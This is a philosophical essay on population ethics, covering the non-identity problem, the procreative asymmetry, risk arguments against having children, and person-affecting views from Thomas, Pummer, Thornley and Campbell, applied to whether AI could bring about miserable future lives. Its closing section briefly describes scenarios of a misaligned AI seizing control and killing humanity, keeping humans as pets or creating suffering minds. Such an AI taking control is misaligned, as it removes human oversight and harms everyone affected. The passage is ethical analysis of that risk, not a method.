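### Better-off people who would be someone else

Thomas's third case is a version of the non-identity problem. Under Act 1, Eve, Cain and Abel would have slightly good lives. Under Act 2, three different people would have much better lives, but Adam would be slightly worse off. On a "wide" view, we ought to choose Act 2, because it matters that future people are better off even if they are different people. On a "narrow" view, we ought to choose Act 1, because Adam has a complaint about Act 2 but nobody has a complaint about Act 1, since Eve, Cain and Abel have good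 lives and could not have been better off.

Many philosophers have considered the narrow verdict a decisive objection to person-affecting views. Elliott Thornley's *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* lists a growing number who accept the verdict, including Roberts and Mogensen, and others, such as Frick, who have developed wide views to avoid it.

Mogensen defends a narrow claim about obligation with the example of Hiroko, who has an infection. If she conceives now, her child will be born blind, and if she waits a year, she will have a different child who can see. Mogensen assumes, as most people do, that blindness makes a life go less well, and he agrees that it would be better if Hiroko waited. But he denies that she has to wait. She may have the blind child if the only alternative is no child, and she may remain childless if the only alternative is a sighted child, so he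 sees no reason why she may not have a blind child instead of a sighted one.

The lunch example shows that permissions do not always link up in this way, so the argument can't prove that Hiroko may go ahead. Mogensen accepts this and claims only that anyone who thinks she must wait has to explain why the permissions fail to link up here. One explanation is that it would be too demanding to forbid her to have a blind child if she could have no other. He replies that she would still be permitted to have the blind child even if she would be just as content without children.

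Mogensen adds that distant generations will probably be richer and healthier than we are, so improving their lives will usually mean replacing people who would already be well off with people who would be even better off. Few of us think parents must delay conception to have a child with unusually sharp senses, and he thinks improving the far future is more like that case than like Hiroko's.

The dispute matters less for miserable lives. Thomas changes the case so that Eve, Cain and Abel would have slightly bad lives under Act 1, and happy people would replace them under Act 2. Adam still has a small complaint about Act 2, but three people have complaints about Act 1, and these could easily outweigh his. Narrow and wide views can therefore both imply that we ought to choose Act 2. The woman has to choose between the two views only when she compares futures that differ in how happy their people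 are.

### The risk argument against having children

Uncertainty raises the problem of Mixed Addition within a single family. The couple in the first example knew how their child's life would go, but real parents don't. In *Children into this world?* (BMJ, 2022), the bioethicist Matti Häyry restates an argument that some sources credit to him. It holds that any life can turn out so badly that it is not worth living for the person who lives it, so having a child is an unacceptable gamble. He reports that colleagues find this ridiculously timid, since we could hardly do anything if we had to rule out every disaster. Häyry concedes that they may be right and that gambling for a good cause may be permissible, but he asks whether the cause is good in this case.

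Benatar has a similar, less well-known argument that compares having a child to Russian roulette with the gun aimed at the child. Erik Magnusson quotes it in *On Risk-Based Arguments for Anti-natalism* (2022) and thinks this version fails but that a better one may succeed. Whether it is permissible to expose someone to a risk normally depends on how bad the harm would be, how likely it is, and what justifies taking the risk. Surgeons may perform a dangerous operation on an unconscious patient if it is the only way to save the patient's life. But a child who is never conceived is in no danger. Magnusson cites Seana Shiffrin's distinction between benefits that protect someone from a greater harm and "pure" benefits, which do not. If existence is a benefit at all, it is a pure one, and pure benefits seem to justify much less risk when the person has not consented.

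A case of Pummer's shows how the asymmetry sharpens the argument. You can press a button that creates Amy. There is a 99% chance that she will have 60 years of happiness and no suffering, and a 1% chance that she will have 6 months of suffering and no happiness. Nothing requires you to create a happy person, so the 99% chance seems to give you no reason to press the button, while the 1% chance of creating a miserable person gives you a reason not to. So it seems you should not press it, however small the risk.

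Pummer rejects this reasoning, following Thomas. The small risk of suffering gives a fairly weak requiring reason against pressing, and the large chance of happiness gives a strong permitting reason in favour. In expectation, Amy would have 59.4 years of happiness and about two days of suffering. Pressing the button is therefore permissible but not required.

This seems the right verdict about Amy. But if the 1% chance comes up, she gets none of the happiness that was supposed to justify the risk, having had only a good chance of it. To accept Pummer's answer, the woman has to believe that good prospects can justify creating someone who turns out to be miserable. Thomas's principles tie this belief closely to the belief that Eve and Cain can justify creating Abel.

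### Three principles for risky choices

Economists and decision theorists usually handle risk by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. Thomas points out that this method, expected utility theory, assumes a consistent ranking: if we ought to choose X over Y and Y over Z, we ought to choose X over Z. The asymmetry seems to violate that condition, so he can't simply apply the standard theory. He instead proposes three principles about when two choices are so alike that the same answer must hold for both. If choosing between A and B is like choosing between C and D in this way, a duty to choose A implies a duty to choose C, and a duty to choose B implies a duty to choose D.

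Each state of the world gives a person a pair of results, one under each option, and either result may be never existing. Under the first principle, personwise supervenience, it doesn't matter which state produces a given pair, as long as the pair's probability stays the same. In this example, a fair coin decides what happens to Adam.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Adam under A | 10 | 2 |
| Adam under B | 5 | 8 |
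| Adam under C | 2 | 10 |
| Adam under D | 8 | 5 |

In the choice between A and B, Adam has a 50% chance of facing the pair 10 and 5 and a 50% chance of facing the pair 2 and 8. The choice between C and D gives him the same chances with heads and tails reversed, so we should treat the two choices alike.

Under statewise supervenience, it doesn't matter which person gets which pair of results in a given state. The next table shows what happens to Adam and Eve if the coin lands heads.

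| | Adam | Eve |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 8 |
| C | 2 | 10 |
| D | 8 | 5 |

In both choices, one person faces the pair 10 and 5 and another faces the pair 2 and 8. The only change is which person faces which pair. If the numbers also match when the coin lands tails, we should again treat the choices alike.

Under scale invariance, the number of people who share the same pattern of interests does not matter. If Eve's interests match Adam's exactly, adding her does not change what we ought to do.

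| | Adam | Eve |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 5 |
| C | 10 | never exists |
| D | 5 | never exists |

Together, the principles can turn a gamble into a choice without risk. In the coin example, Adam gets 10 instead of 5 on heads and 2 instead of 8 on tails. Scale invariance lets us add Eve with the same prospects. Personwise supervenience then lets us swap heads and tails for Eve alone, so that however the coin lands, one of them gets 10 instead of 5 and the other gets 2 instead of 8. Finally, statewise supervenience lets us swap the two people on tails, so that Adam always gets 10 instead of 5 and Eve always gets 2 instead of 8.

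Thomas's main result, the Supervenience Theorem, is that, given the three principles, any theory of what to do when there is no risk completely determines what to do when there is. Someone who maximises total welfare in cases without risk must maximise expected total welfare in cases with it. Someone who maximises average welfare must maximise the expected total divided by the expected number of people, which can differ greatly from the expected average. Suppose a fair coin is tossed, and heads leads to one person at welfare 10, while tails leads to nine people at 0. The average is 10 on heads and 0 on tails, so the expected average is 5. But the expected total and the expected number of people are both 5, so their ratio is 1.

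The same steps work for Amy if we replace the coin with a draw that has a hundred equally likely results, one of which makes her miserable. The principles then imply that we should treat creating Amy the same way as creating 99 people who will certainly be happy and one who will certainly be miserable. So if the woman accepts all three principles and denies that happy people can ever make up for a miserable one, she must also accept the risk argument against having children.

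She could reject one of the principles instead. In the comments under *Teruji Thomas, 'The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term'*, a forum post by Pablo (2019), MichaelStJules doubts that every trade-off between people is like a trade-off within one person's life, and explains why people who care about equality might object. Suppose one of Adam and Eve will do well and the other badly. Many of us would rather toss a coin than decide in advance that Adam will lose, but statewise supervenience makes these equivalent. Or suppose Adam and Eve each have an even chance of doing well. Some people would prefer them to share the same fate, so that neither ends up worse off than the other, but under personwise supervenience it makes no difference whether they do.

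The objection about fair chances would help the woman defend ordinary parents. She could hold that it is worse to create a particular person who is certain to be miserable than to create a hundred people who each have a 1% risk of being miserable. But that would give her little reason to condemn a long future with a few miserable people in it, because nobody can know in advance who they will be.

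### The wide, hard rule

To complete the theory, Thomas has to choose a rule for cases without risk. In the talk he chooses one that is both wide and hard, which he thinks is probably the most popular combination, and which permits Mixed Addition. The rule applies to a choice between two options. Let A be the option with more people, or with the same number. Some of A's contingent people, who would not exist under B, match the contingent people in B in number, and the rest are a surplus. Thomas adds up three things:

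- the difference between A and B in the total welfare of the necessary people;
- the difference in total welfare between the matched number of contingent people in A and the contingent people in B;
- the total welfare of the surplus people in A, but only if it is negative.

No particular people make up the surplus, so we have to divide the welfare of A's contingent people between the matched number and the surplus. If we divide it in proportion to their numbers, we can write the rule as a formula:

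Score of A over B = (N<sub>A</sub> − N<sub>B</sub>) + (c<sub>B</sub> × a − C<sub>B</sub>) + min(0, (c<sub>A</sub> − c<sub>B</sub>) × a)

Here N<sub>A</sub> and N<sub>B</sub> are the total welfare of the necessary people under each option, c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> are the numbers of contingent people, C<sub>B</sub> is the total welfare of B's contingent people, and a is the average welfare of A's contingent people. The last term is the smaller of the surplus total and zero. We ought to choose A if the score is positive and B if it is negative, and we may choose either if it is zero.

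The table applies the formula to Thomas's cases, using 10 for a good life, 1 for a slightly good life and −1 for a slightly bad one.

| Choice | Necessary people | Matched people | Surplus people | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two people at 10 and one at −1 | 0 | 0 | +19, which counts as 0 | Either is permissible |
| Add three people at 10, taking Adam from 10 to 9 | −1 | 0 | +30, which counts as 0 | Do not add them |
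| Replace three people at 1 with three others at 10, taking Adam from 10 to 9 | −1 | +27 | none | Replace them |
| Replace three people at −1 with three others at 10, taking Adam from 10 to 9 | −1 | +33 | none | Replace them |
| Add three people at −1 | 0 | 0 | −3 | Do not add them |

Under risk, the same formula applies, with expected numbers and totals replacing the certain ones. When we compare a future with more generations to one in which the present generation is the last, the matched term is zero because nobody in the second future is contingent. If the later generations would be happy on balance, the surplus term is also zero, which leaves only the effects on people now alive. The rule therefore implies the woman's neutrality about extinction.

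If two populated futures have the same expected number of people, there is no surplus, and the rule gives the same result as total utilitarianism. This may surprise her, because the happiness of future people then counts in full, even though it would give her no reason to bring about a populated future.

The proportional division also has an awkward consequence. Suppose a short future would contain ten billion people with an average welfare of 10, and a longer one would contain twenty billion different people with an average of 9. The rule compares ten billion people at 9 with ten billion at 10 and gives no weight to the other ten billion happy people. It therefore ranks the longer future ten billion points lower, although everyone in it might be glad to be alive. A narrow view avoids this result because nobody in the longer future need have a complaint.

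### Choices that go round in a circle

Thomas limits the rule to pairs of options because verdicts about pairs may not fit together. Pummer gives an example that Parfit put to the philosopher Larry Temkin in the 1980s.

| | Amy | Bobby | Carley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 100 | 50 | never exists |
| Option B | never exists | 100 | 50 |
| Option C | 50 | never exists | 100 |

If we consider only how much better off particular people could have been, A beats C for Amy's sake, B beats A for Bobby's, and C beats B for Carley's, so whatever we choose, we ought to have chosen something else. Pummer mentions that we could treat the complaints about all three options as equally strong, let permitting reasons make every option permissible, or allow whichever option loses by the least. The wide, hard rule avoids this problem because the total is 150 under every option, so each comparison comes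 out at zero.

Other cases do cause it trouble. Thomas compares the problem to Condorcet's voting paradox, in which one majority prefers X to Y, another prefers Y to Z, and a third prefers Z to X. Voting theorists have methods for picking a winner anyway, and Thomas suggests borrowing them. One of these, the beatpath method, lets a chain of victories overturn a direct defeat if every victory in the chain is larger than the defeat.

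Stijn, another reader who commented under Pablo's post, has a counterexample. In situation 1, one person lives at 100. In situation 2, the same person is at 400, and there are a thousand others at 0. In situation 3, those thousand are at 1 and the original person is at −100. Applying the wide, hard rule to each pair gives these results:

- Situation 2 beats situation 1 by 300, because the original person gains and the others count for nothing.
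- Situation 3 beats situation 2 by 500, because everyone exists in both and the thousand gain more than the original person loses.
- Situation 1 beats situation 3 by 200, because the thousand are now surplus people whose happiness does not count.

Situation 1 defeats situation 3 by the smallest of the three margins, so the beatpath method overturns that defeat and selects situation 3. In situation 3, a happy person becomes miserable so that a thousand people can have lives barely worth living. If situation 2 were not available, the method would select situation 1 instead. MichaelStJules agrees with the calculation and notes that an option like situation 2 would have to be possible in practice. He adds that such options are imaginable, since people might create many animals or artificial minds to benefit those who already exist.

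The example shows that a plausible rule for choosing between two options can fail when there are three. This limits how far the woman can rely on the rule, since a choice about whether to do something now, later or never has three options.

### Counting with and without offsetting

In a choice between two options, the wide, hard rule still gives a clear answer to the question about happy and miserable futures. It combines the surplus people's expected happiness and misery into one total, so a large chance that they will be happy can outweigh a small chance that they will be miserable. A rule without offsetting counts the expected misery in full but gives no weight to the expected happiness of new people.

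Suppose a decision would lead to a billion new people and affect no one else. They would either all be happy, at 10 points each, or all be miserable, at −40 each. The table shows how many points, in billions, count for or against the decision under each rule.

| Chance that they are all miserable | Expected total | With offsetting | Without offsetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | +7.5 | 0 | −2 |
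| 25% | −2.5 | −2.5 | −10 |
| 100% | −40 | −40 | −40 |

With offsetting, the decision is open to objection only if the chance of misery exceeds 20%, the point at which expected happiness equals expected misery. Without offsetting, any chance of misery is an objection, and only benefits to people who exist anyway could outweigh it.

The threshold depends heavily on the size of the two futures. If the miserable future would contain a thousand times as many people as the happy one, the expected misery exceeds the expected happiness once the probability of the miserable future passes about one in 4,000. So people who accept offsetting can still object to a very unlikely miserable future if it would be large or bad enough. They have to estimate how large and how good the happy futures are, whereas people who reject offsetting can ignore the happy futures.

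Some writers reject offsetting even within a single life. In an article on the website of the Center for Reducing Suffering, Simon Knutsson holds that positive welfare can never counterbalance suffering, and that there is no such thing as positive welfare. He concludes that the best possible population size is zero. A less extreme theorist could accept that the happiness in Eve's life makes up for her headaches but deny that it makes up for Abel's misery. If that theorist also accepts Thomas's three principles, however, they must accept the risk argument, and so the same practical conclusion about having children.

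Under Thomas's rule, the happiness of others can offset a person's misery only if we could not have had that happiness without the misery. In Mixed Addition, we can only create Abel, Eve and Cain together or create none of them. Suppose instead that we could choose between creating all three and creating just Eve and Cain. Eve and Cain would then exist either way, so they are necessary people, and Abel alone is the surplus. He counts for −1, so we ought to leave him out.

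The same is true of probabilities. Suppose the billion people will exist in any case, though their identities may vary, and a policy would cut the chance that they are miserable from 5% to 4%. Without offsetting, the policy is worth 0.4 billion points, all from avoided misery. With offsetting, it is worth 0.5 billion, because the happiness that replaces the misery also counts. The two rules have sharply different implications for whether such a future should exist at all, but the policy is an improvement under both, and either could require the present generation to make some sacrifice for it.

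Thomas ends his talk on a similar point. He says that the asymmetry makes the long-run future less important in one sense, but that many versions of it would still require the present generation to make sacrifices to improve future lives in particular ways, such as by making miserable lives rarer and less bad.

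## When happy lives may excuse miserable ones, 2024 to 2026

Under Thomas's rule, the misery in a mixed future doesn't count against it if the surplus people are happy on balance. This may seem to dismiss the misery too quickly, since someone can accept that Eve and Cain justify creating Abel and still feel that Abel's misery is a strong reason to avoid that future. In a working paper from July 2024, Pummer develops a theory that allows both views, because it holds that happiness and suffering give different kinds of reason.

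### How happiness excuses suffering

As in the case of the couple, suffering in a new life gives a requiring reason against creating it, which grows stronger with the amount of suffering, while happiness gives only a permitting reason in favour. Pummer adds that the permitting reason supports one option over another only to the extent that the first would bring about more happiness. If we are going to create a particular person, we have a requiring reason to make that person happier.

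A further rule, the Reasons-Wrongness Link, uses these reasons to determine which acts are wrong. An act is wrong if and only if, compared with at least one alternative, the requiring reasons on balance favour the alternative and the permitting reasons for the act are too weak to make up for this. Suppose you could save nobody, or lose your legs to save either one stranger or two. Saving nobody is permissible, because saving anyone would mean losing your legs. But saving only one is wrong, because you would lose no more by saving both.

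In Pummer's Happy Amy case, you can create Amy, who would have 60 years of happiness and six months of suffering. Pummer thinks the happiness is enough to excuse the suffering, so you may create her or decline to.

Thomas would reach the same verdict more simply, since Amy's life is good overall and so gives no reason against creating her. Pummer keeps the reason against creating her because it helps with the non-identity problem. Suppose you could instead create Bobby, who would have 60 years of happiness and no suffering. The requiring reasons now favour Bobby over Amy, and since Amy would be no happier than Bobby, nothing permits you to choose her over him. It is therefore wrong to create Amy if you could create Bobby instead, although you may still create nobody.

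### Albert, Zara and Zeke

Pummer then divides Amy's happiness and suffering between two people. A button would create Albert, who would have 60 years of happiness, and Zara, who would live for six months and do nothing but suffer. The totals are unchanged, but Pummer expects many of us to think pressing this button is wrong. One explanation is that happiness can excuse suffering only within the same life.

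Pummer rejects that explanation because he finds one of its implications "implausibly extreme". If happiness could never excuse suffering in another life, it would be wrong to press a button that would fill a distant planet with billions of very happy people and, unavoidably, one person whose life would be slightly worse than no life. It would be wrong no matter how many happy people there would be. He accepts only the weaker claim that happiness gives a stronger permitting reason when it belongs to the person who suffers.

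The harder case is Zeke, who would suffer for 60 years without any happiness. Pummer suspects that it could be permissible to create him as an unavoidable side effect of creating billions of very happy people, though he calls this more controversial. A great many people would have grounds to favour the act, and he thinks those grounds combined could be strong enough to answer Zeke's complaint.

But he thinks it would be wrong to create Zeke along with any number of people who would be only marginally happy. This is a form of partial aggregation, the view that many people's interests can together outweigh one person's only if each of those interests is substantial enough. A total utilitarian can't set such a threshold. If Zeke's life were worth −40 and each marginally happy life +0.001, just over 40,000 of those lives would outweigh his.

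These verdicts rest on intuitions about cases, and Pummer doesn't say how many happy lives it takes to excuse a miserable one. So the woman still has no answer about the future described earlier, in which one person in ten thousand is miserable. Each miserable life in that future would come with about ten thousand others, many more than the one in Zara's case but far fewer than the billions in Zeke's.

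### Views that allow no such excuse

Other theorists do not appeal to compensation between people. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley adds a "very hard" category to Thomas's soft and hard views. A very hard view never permits creating happy people if doing so involves creating a miserable person or harming anyone who would exist anyway. Thornley classes Pummer's view as soft and a 2019 theory by Michael McDermott as very hard.

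On McDermott's theory, an option is wrong if someone can reasonably object to it. People can reasonably object if another option would be better for them and would result in less total harm. Abel can object to Mixed Addition, since no one would have been harmed if no one had been created. This theory therefore also favours a peaceful extinction over a long future that includes people like Abel, with or without AI.

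The theory also has trouble with a case from Campbell (2026), in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*.

| | Ella | Fred |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | −9 | never exists |
| Option 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Option 3 | −10 | 1,000 |

Ella would surely object to Option 1. Only Option 2 is better for her, but it results in 999 units of harm because Fred would get 1 when he could have had 1,000. Option 1 results in only 10 units, the difference between Ella's −9 and the 1 she could have had. Ella therefore has no reasonable objection in McDermott's sense, so on McDermott's view we may create one miserable person when we could have created two people with good lives. Pummer's rule avoids this verdict because Option 2 defeats Option 1 in a direct comparison.

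Campbell then considers theories that permit every act that harms nobody, leaving aside choices between different happy people, and proves that each has at least one of four flaws: it requires us to avoid creating people merely because their good lives could have been better, it permits the kind of choice just described, it permits unlimited harm, or it allows situations in which every option is wrong. The proof may not cover Pummer's theory, because that theory could forbid creating someone whose life contained a lot of suffering and was barely good overall. But Campbell doubts that any other kind of theory could support the asymmetry and avoid all four flaws.

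### Misery that still counts

A permitting reason alone does not weaken the reasons against an act. Pummer illustrates the problem with a red button that would save Fred from breaking his toe and, as a side effect, create Amy, who would have 60 happy years and six months of suffering. He thinks you must press it. But six months of suffering is worse than a broken toe, so the requiring reasons seem to weigh against pressing on balance, and it would then be permissible to let Fred break his toe.

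Pummer's solution is silencing. To the extent that Amy's happiness gives you a permitting reason to create her, it also weakens or removes the requiring reason that her suffering gives you not to. If it removes that reason, the only requiring reason left concerns Fred's toe, so you have to press the button.

Other people's happiness does not silence suffering in this way. In Miserable Non-Identity II, you have to press one of two buttons. Red creates Amy, who has six months of suffering and no happiness. Green creates a hundred people with 100 years of happiness each, along with Bobby, who has three years of suffering and no happiness. Pummer assumes that the hundred happy people make it permissible to press green. But none of their happiness is Bobby's, so his suffering still counts in full. The requiring reasons favour red, because Amy would suffer two and a half years less than Bobby,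 and you may also press red. If the happy people could silence Bobby's suffering, only Amy's would count, and you would have to press green.

To combine the two cases, suppose a button would save Fred's toe and create billions of very happy people, along with one person who would suffer for six months and have no happiness. The happy people may make it permissible to press the button, but the suffering still outweighs Fred's toe, so it is also permissible not to press it. Pummer is not committed to the exact principle and leaves the details of silencing open. But without some limit of this kind, a small benefit to people now alive could oblige us to create a future with a great deal of misery.

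### When slowing is permitted and when it is required

Pummer doesn't discuss AI, but his theory applies to any technology that would lead to a future with both happy and miserable people. In this example, each person would experience either only happiness or only suffering.

| | People now alive | Later happy people | Later miserable people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never build it | No change | None | None |
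| Build it now | Some benefit | Ten billion | One million |
| Build it later | No change | Ten billion others, equally happy | One thousand |

If we must either build the technology now or never build it, the misery of a million people gives us a requiring reason not to build it. Suppose this reason outweighs the benefit to people now alive, and that the ten billion happy people give us a strong enough permitting reason to go ahead anyway. Then we may either build it or refuse to. Someone who campaigned for a ban would be asking for something permissible, but she couldn't accuse the builders of acting wrongly.

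The verdict changes if we can also build the AI later. Waiting would mean 999,000 fewer miserable people and just as much happiness, so, as in the choice between Amy and Bobby, the happiness of future people gives us no permitting reason to build now rather than later. Only the benefit to people now alive supports building now. If that benefit matters less than the extra misery, building now is wrong, and we would have to either build later or never build.

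If waiting also meant fewer happy people, their lost happiness would give us a permitting reason to build now, and this might excuse the extra misery. Slowing would then be permissible but not required. The strength of the permitting reason depends on how much happiness the delay would prevent, not on the total happiness of the future. If the benefit to people now alive outweighed the misery, we would have a requiring reason to build now, and slowing could even be wrong.

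The woman can't work out from Pummer's theory alone which of these verdicts applies to AI. He largely leaves open how to weigh benefits to existing people against the suffering of new ones, and he introduces silencing only for cases without uncertainty. He also allows that the reason against creating a miserable person may be stronger than the reason against letting one come into existence. A company that builds a dangerous system might therefore have a stronger reason to stop than a government has to stop it.

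Pummer also leaves open how far a chance of future happiness can excuse abandoning existing people. He imagines a choice between saving a hundred people for certain and taking a one-in-a-billion chance of creating 10<sup>20</sup> happy people. The gamble would create 100 billion happy lives in expectation, but he does not commit himself to judging it by that figure. He thinks it would be permissible to let the hundred die if the attempt to create the happy people were very likely to succeed. AI developers would need a much stronger claim than that to excuse gambling with billions of existing lives.

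### Thornley's non-identity dilemma

All of this assumes that we may decline to create happy people. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* challenges every theory with that implication. Thornley's Effective Altruism Forum post *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views* (EJT, 2024) gives a shorter version. The argument begins with a choice between creating Amy with a welfare of 1 and creating Bobby with a welfare of 100. Narrow views permit either choice, while wide views require us to create Bobby. Thornley argues that both kinds of view have problems.

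Against narrow views, he adds a third option.

| | Amy | Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1 | never exists |
| Option 2 | never exists | 100 |
| Option 3 | 10 | 10 |

There are three things a narrow view might imply, and Thornley finds each of them implausible:

- If Option 1 is still permissible, we may choose it even though Option 3 would be better for Amy, give Bobby a good life and make the two equal.
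- If Option 3 is permissible, we may reduce Bobby's welfare from 100 to 10 just to add Amy with a mediocre life.
- If only Option 2 is permissible, adding Option 3 has made Option 1 wrong, even though Option 3 is itself wrong.

Thornley compares the last result to a story in which the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser orders apple pie when offered apple or blueberry, then switches to blueberry when told there is also cherry.

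Pummer's theory is narrow when nobody would suffer, and his rule leads to the last result. Option 3 defeats Option 1 for Amy's sake, and Option 2 defeats Option 3 for Bobby's. He could reply that this is less arbitrary than Morgenbesser's order. Once Option 3 is available, Amy can complain about Option 1 because she could have had a better life. Morgenbesser has no comparable reason to change his mind when cherry pie becomes available.

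That reply seems reasonable for Amy and Bobby, but the same pattern is a more serious problem in a case that Thornley takes from Tomi Francis. If we do nothing, a hundred people will have a welfare level of 40. Option B would raise them to 41 and add ten billion people at 41. Option C would leave the hundred at 40 and add the same ten billion at 100. Francis argues that B is better than the status quo and C is better than B, so adding the happy people makes the world better. Pummer can accept that conclusion, because his theory is about which acts are wrong.

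His rule, however, seems to make C compulsory if nobody would suffer. B defeats the status quo for the sake of the hundred, C defeats B for the sake of the ten billion, and nothing defeats C. If B were unavailable, we would be free not to create the ten billion, but because B is available, we would have to create them, even though choosing B would be wrong.

Campbell and Kaczmarek (2025), in *The Parent Trap*, raise a similar objection to theories on which an act's wrongness depends in some way on whether the agent performs it. Wilma could remain childless, with a welfare of 10. She could have a miserable daughter, Pebbles, at −1, which would meet Wilma's emotional needs and raise her own welfare to 12. Or she could undergo a cure that would let her have a happy Pebbles at 10 but reduce Wilma's welfare to 2. On these theories, she can avoid acting wrongly only by taking the cure and having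 the child. Creating the miserable Pebbles would be wrong, but remaining childless would also be wrong, because Wilma would have been better off creating her.

In cases like these, the woman might lose her permission to refuse AI altogether. Suppose we could do without AI, build a version that would benefit us but contain miserable minds, or build a version full of happy minds that would leave us much worse off. If having the miserable version as an option made it our duty to build the happy one, a theory meant to leave us free not to create happy beings would no longer do so. To prevent this, she could hold that a wrong option can't make another option wrong. She would then have to reject Pummer's rule in its present form and accept one of Thornley's other two results about Amy and Bobby.

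Wide views avoid the trouble with the three options, since they already require us to choose Bobby over Amy. Thornley tests them with two levers. Pulling the left lever creates Amy at welfare level 1, and pulling the right lever prevents Bobby from being created at level 100. We decide about Amy first and Bobby later. Each pull is permissible on its own, because we may create someone with a good life and may decline to create someone happy. But pulling both has the same result as choosing Amy over Bobby, which wide views forbid.

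If a wide view permits us to pull both levers, tying the levers together changes its verdict, even though the results for Amy and Bobby are the same. If it forbids us to pull both, what we may do now depends on what we did long ago. For example, a friend who once declined to have a very happy child might not be allowed to have a slightly less happy one years later, even if that child's life would be wonderful. Thornley argues that no wide view can escape both problems.

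Defenders can say that tying the levers together matters because it removes the options of creating both people or neither. But suppose there are four buttons, for creating only Amy, only Bobby, both or neither. All four options are available, yet a wide view should surely still forbid us to create only Amy when we could have created only Bobby.

In a comment on Thornley's post, Lukas Gloor rejects the demand for a complete theory. Someone who cares mainly about people who exist or are sure to exist may owe possible people only some minimal consideration. It would then be wrong to have an unhappy child if you could easily have had a happier one, but there need not be a single best thing to do for people who might never exist. This fits how most of us think about parents and clearly rules out creating misery carelessly, but it gives much less guidance about whether a trillion miserable lives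 are too many in a future of 10<sup>16</sup> people.

Thornley concludes that, other things being equal, we are required to create happy people. The lives in his examples are all good, so someone persuaded by them could still object to miserable futures. But she would have to give up neutrality about extinction, and the loss of happy generations would become another reason to prevent it. Thornley infers that governments should do more to reduce the risk of extinction this century. Someone who accepts his conclusion would also have to count happy lives in favour of a future that contains both happy and miserable ones, and might then object to it less.

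### Splitting people

The fission argument challenges a supposed advantage of person-affecting views, namely that they don't demand enormous sacrifices for people who may never exist. Thornley imagines that everyone now alive will have a wonderful life, but that humanity will probably die out within a century. By making our lives barely worth living, we could slightly raise the chance that ten billion people will live in each century for the next billion years, for a total of 10<sup>17</sup> wonderful lives. Someone who maximises expected total welfare must accept the sacrifice if it raises the chance by about eight in a hundred million, since eight billion divided by 10<sup>17</sup> is 0.00000008. (Thornley gives 0.0000008, which appears to be a slip.) Hard views forbid the sacrifice, and soft views at most permit it.

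He then considers people who split. Surgeons could divide Anna's brain and put each half into a copy of her body, producing Lefty and Righty, who would both have her memories and character. If she doesn't split, her life will have a welfare of 80. If she does, she will have a welfare of 70 before the operation, and Lefty and Righty will each have 100 after it. A person-affecting theorist has to decide whether Lefty and Righty are contingent people.

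Suppose Lefty and Righty both count as contingent. Then a hard view forbids the split and a soft view permits us to refuse it, because Anna has 70 instead of 80. But the split seems better for Anna. If only the left half of her brain had survived, she would have had a long and happy future as Lefty, and it is hard to see how Righty's survival could make things worse for her. Counting only one of the two as contingent is no better, since nothing relevant distinguishes them.

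A compromise would give Lefty's and Righty's welfare half its usual weight. Thornley tests this with a split that gives Anna 10 and then Lefty and Righty 60 each. The weighted total is 10 + 30 + 30 = 70, which is less than the 80 without a split. But a split that gives Anna 10, Lefty 90 and Righty 10 seems better for Anna than 80, because she and Lefty would have 100 between them and Righty's existence does not make it worse. The split with 60 each has a higher total and is more equal, so it seems better still. The compromise would therefore count as a loss a split that is good for Anna.

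Finally, if neither Lefty nor Righty is contingent, both count in full, and Thornley can rebuild the original problem. He imagines that humans reproduce somewhat like amoebae. Each person splits after 70 years, and one half soon dies while the other lives another 70 years before splitting again. The billion-year future would then consist of our continuations. A person-affecting theorist who adds up welfare and multiplies it by probabilities would have to accept the same huge sacrifice for the same tiny chance.

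Thornley considers the reply that this would not morally be a sacrifice, because the later lives would be good for us. He admits that he has no further arguments on this point. He finds the demand implausible mainly because the loss would be enormous and the chance of success tiny, whoever would benefit. But many people will think it matters greatly whether they are gambling for their own future or giving up their happiness for strangers who need never exist.

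A theorist could also avoid the result by refusing to add up welfare or multiply by tiny probabilities, which Pummer's cautious remarks about numbers would allow. Thornley answers that a total utilitarian could make the same changes and avoid the original sacrifice too. This answer works against anyone who adopts a person-affecting view mainly because it seems less demanding. It is weaker against the woman, whose main reason for neutrality is that people who never exist have no complaint. Ordinary human generations don't continue one another as Lefty continues Anna, so the argument gives her no duty to make sacrifices for the happy people whom extinction would prevent from existing.

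## How misaligned AI could create miserable lives, 2017 to 2026

Whether AI would lead to miserable lives depends partly on what an AI with the wrong goals would do if it took control. Writers on the subject have mostly worried that it would kill everyone. If it did, and then created no beings that can feel, there would be no miserable lives afterward, and the woman would count only the roughly eight billion deaths.

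### An empty world after AI

Philosophers who write about human extinction often distinguish the process of dying out from the empty world that follows. Some think only the process can be bad. On their view, an AI that killed everyone would do something worse than one that killed 99% of us, but only because more people would die. They can still regard extinction as the worst possible catastrophe, and they can count the despair of people who knew that nobody they loved would outlive them as part of the harm.

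Others regard the empty world as a further loss. Parfit thought the difference between killing 99% of humanity and killing everyone was much greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%. Total utilitarians would agree, and Frick might too, for the different reasons described earlier. A third group, including Benatar, condemns the killing but prefers the empty world.

The disagreement is clearest if the AI kills nobody but persuades everyone, with honest arguments, to stop having children. Those who care only about the process would not object, while those who see a further loss would call it a tragedy.

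The woman seems to be among those who care only about the process, but this depends on whether the happy lives in a long human future would offset the miserable ones. If they would, as Thomas's rule allows, she would object only to the AI killing people. If they wouldn't, she would need a further principle, such as a right not to be killed, to explain why preventing every miserable life in that future could not justify the killing.

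Some writers define "humanity" so broadly that an intelligent AI could count as its continuation. That definition doesn't settle whether the AI, or anything it creates, can suffer. *Risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks)* treats this as a separate question from whether humans survive. A misaligned AI might kill all humans with or without creating suffering minds. It might also keep humans as pets, with limited but bearable lives, or fill the universe with severe suffering.

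### Fates worse than extinction

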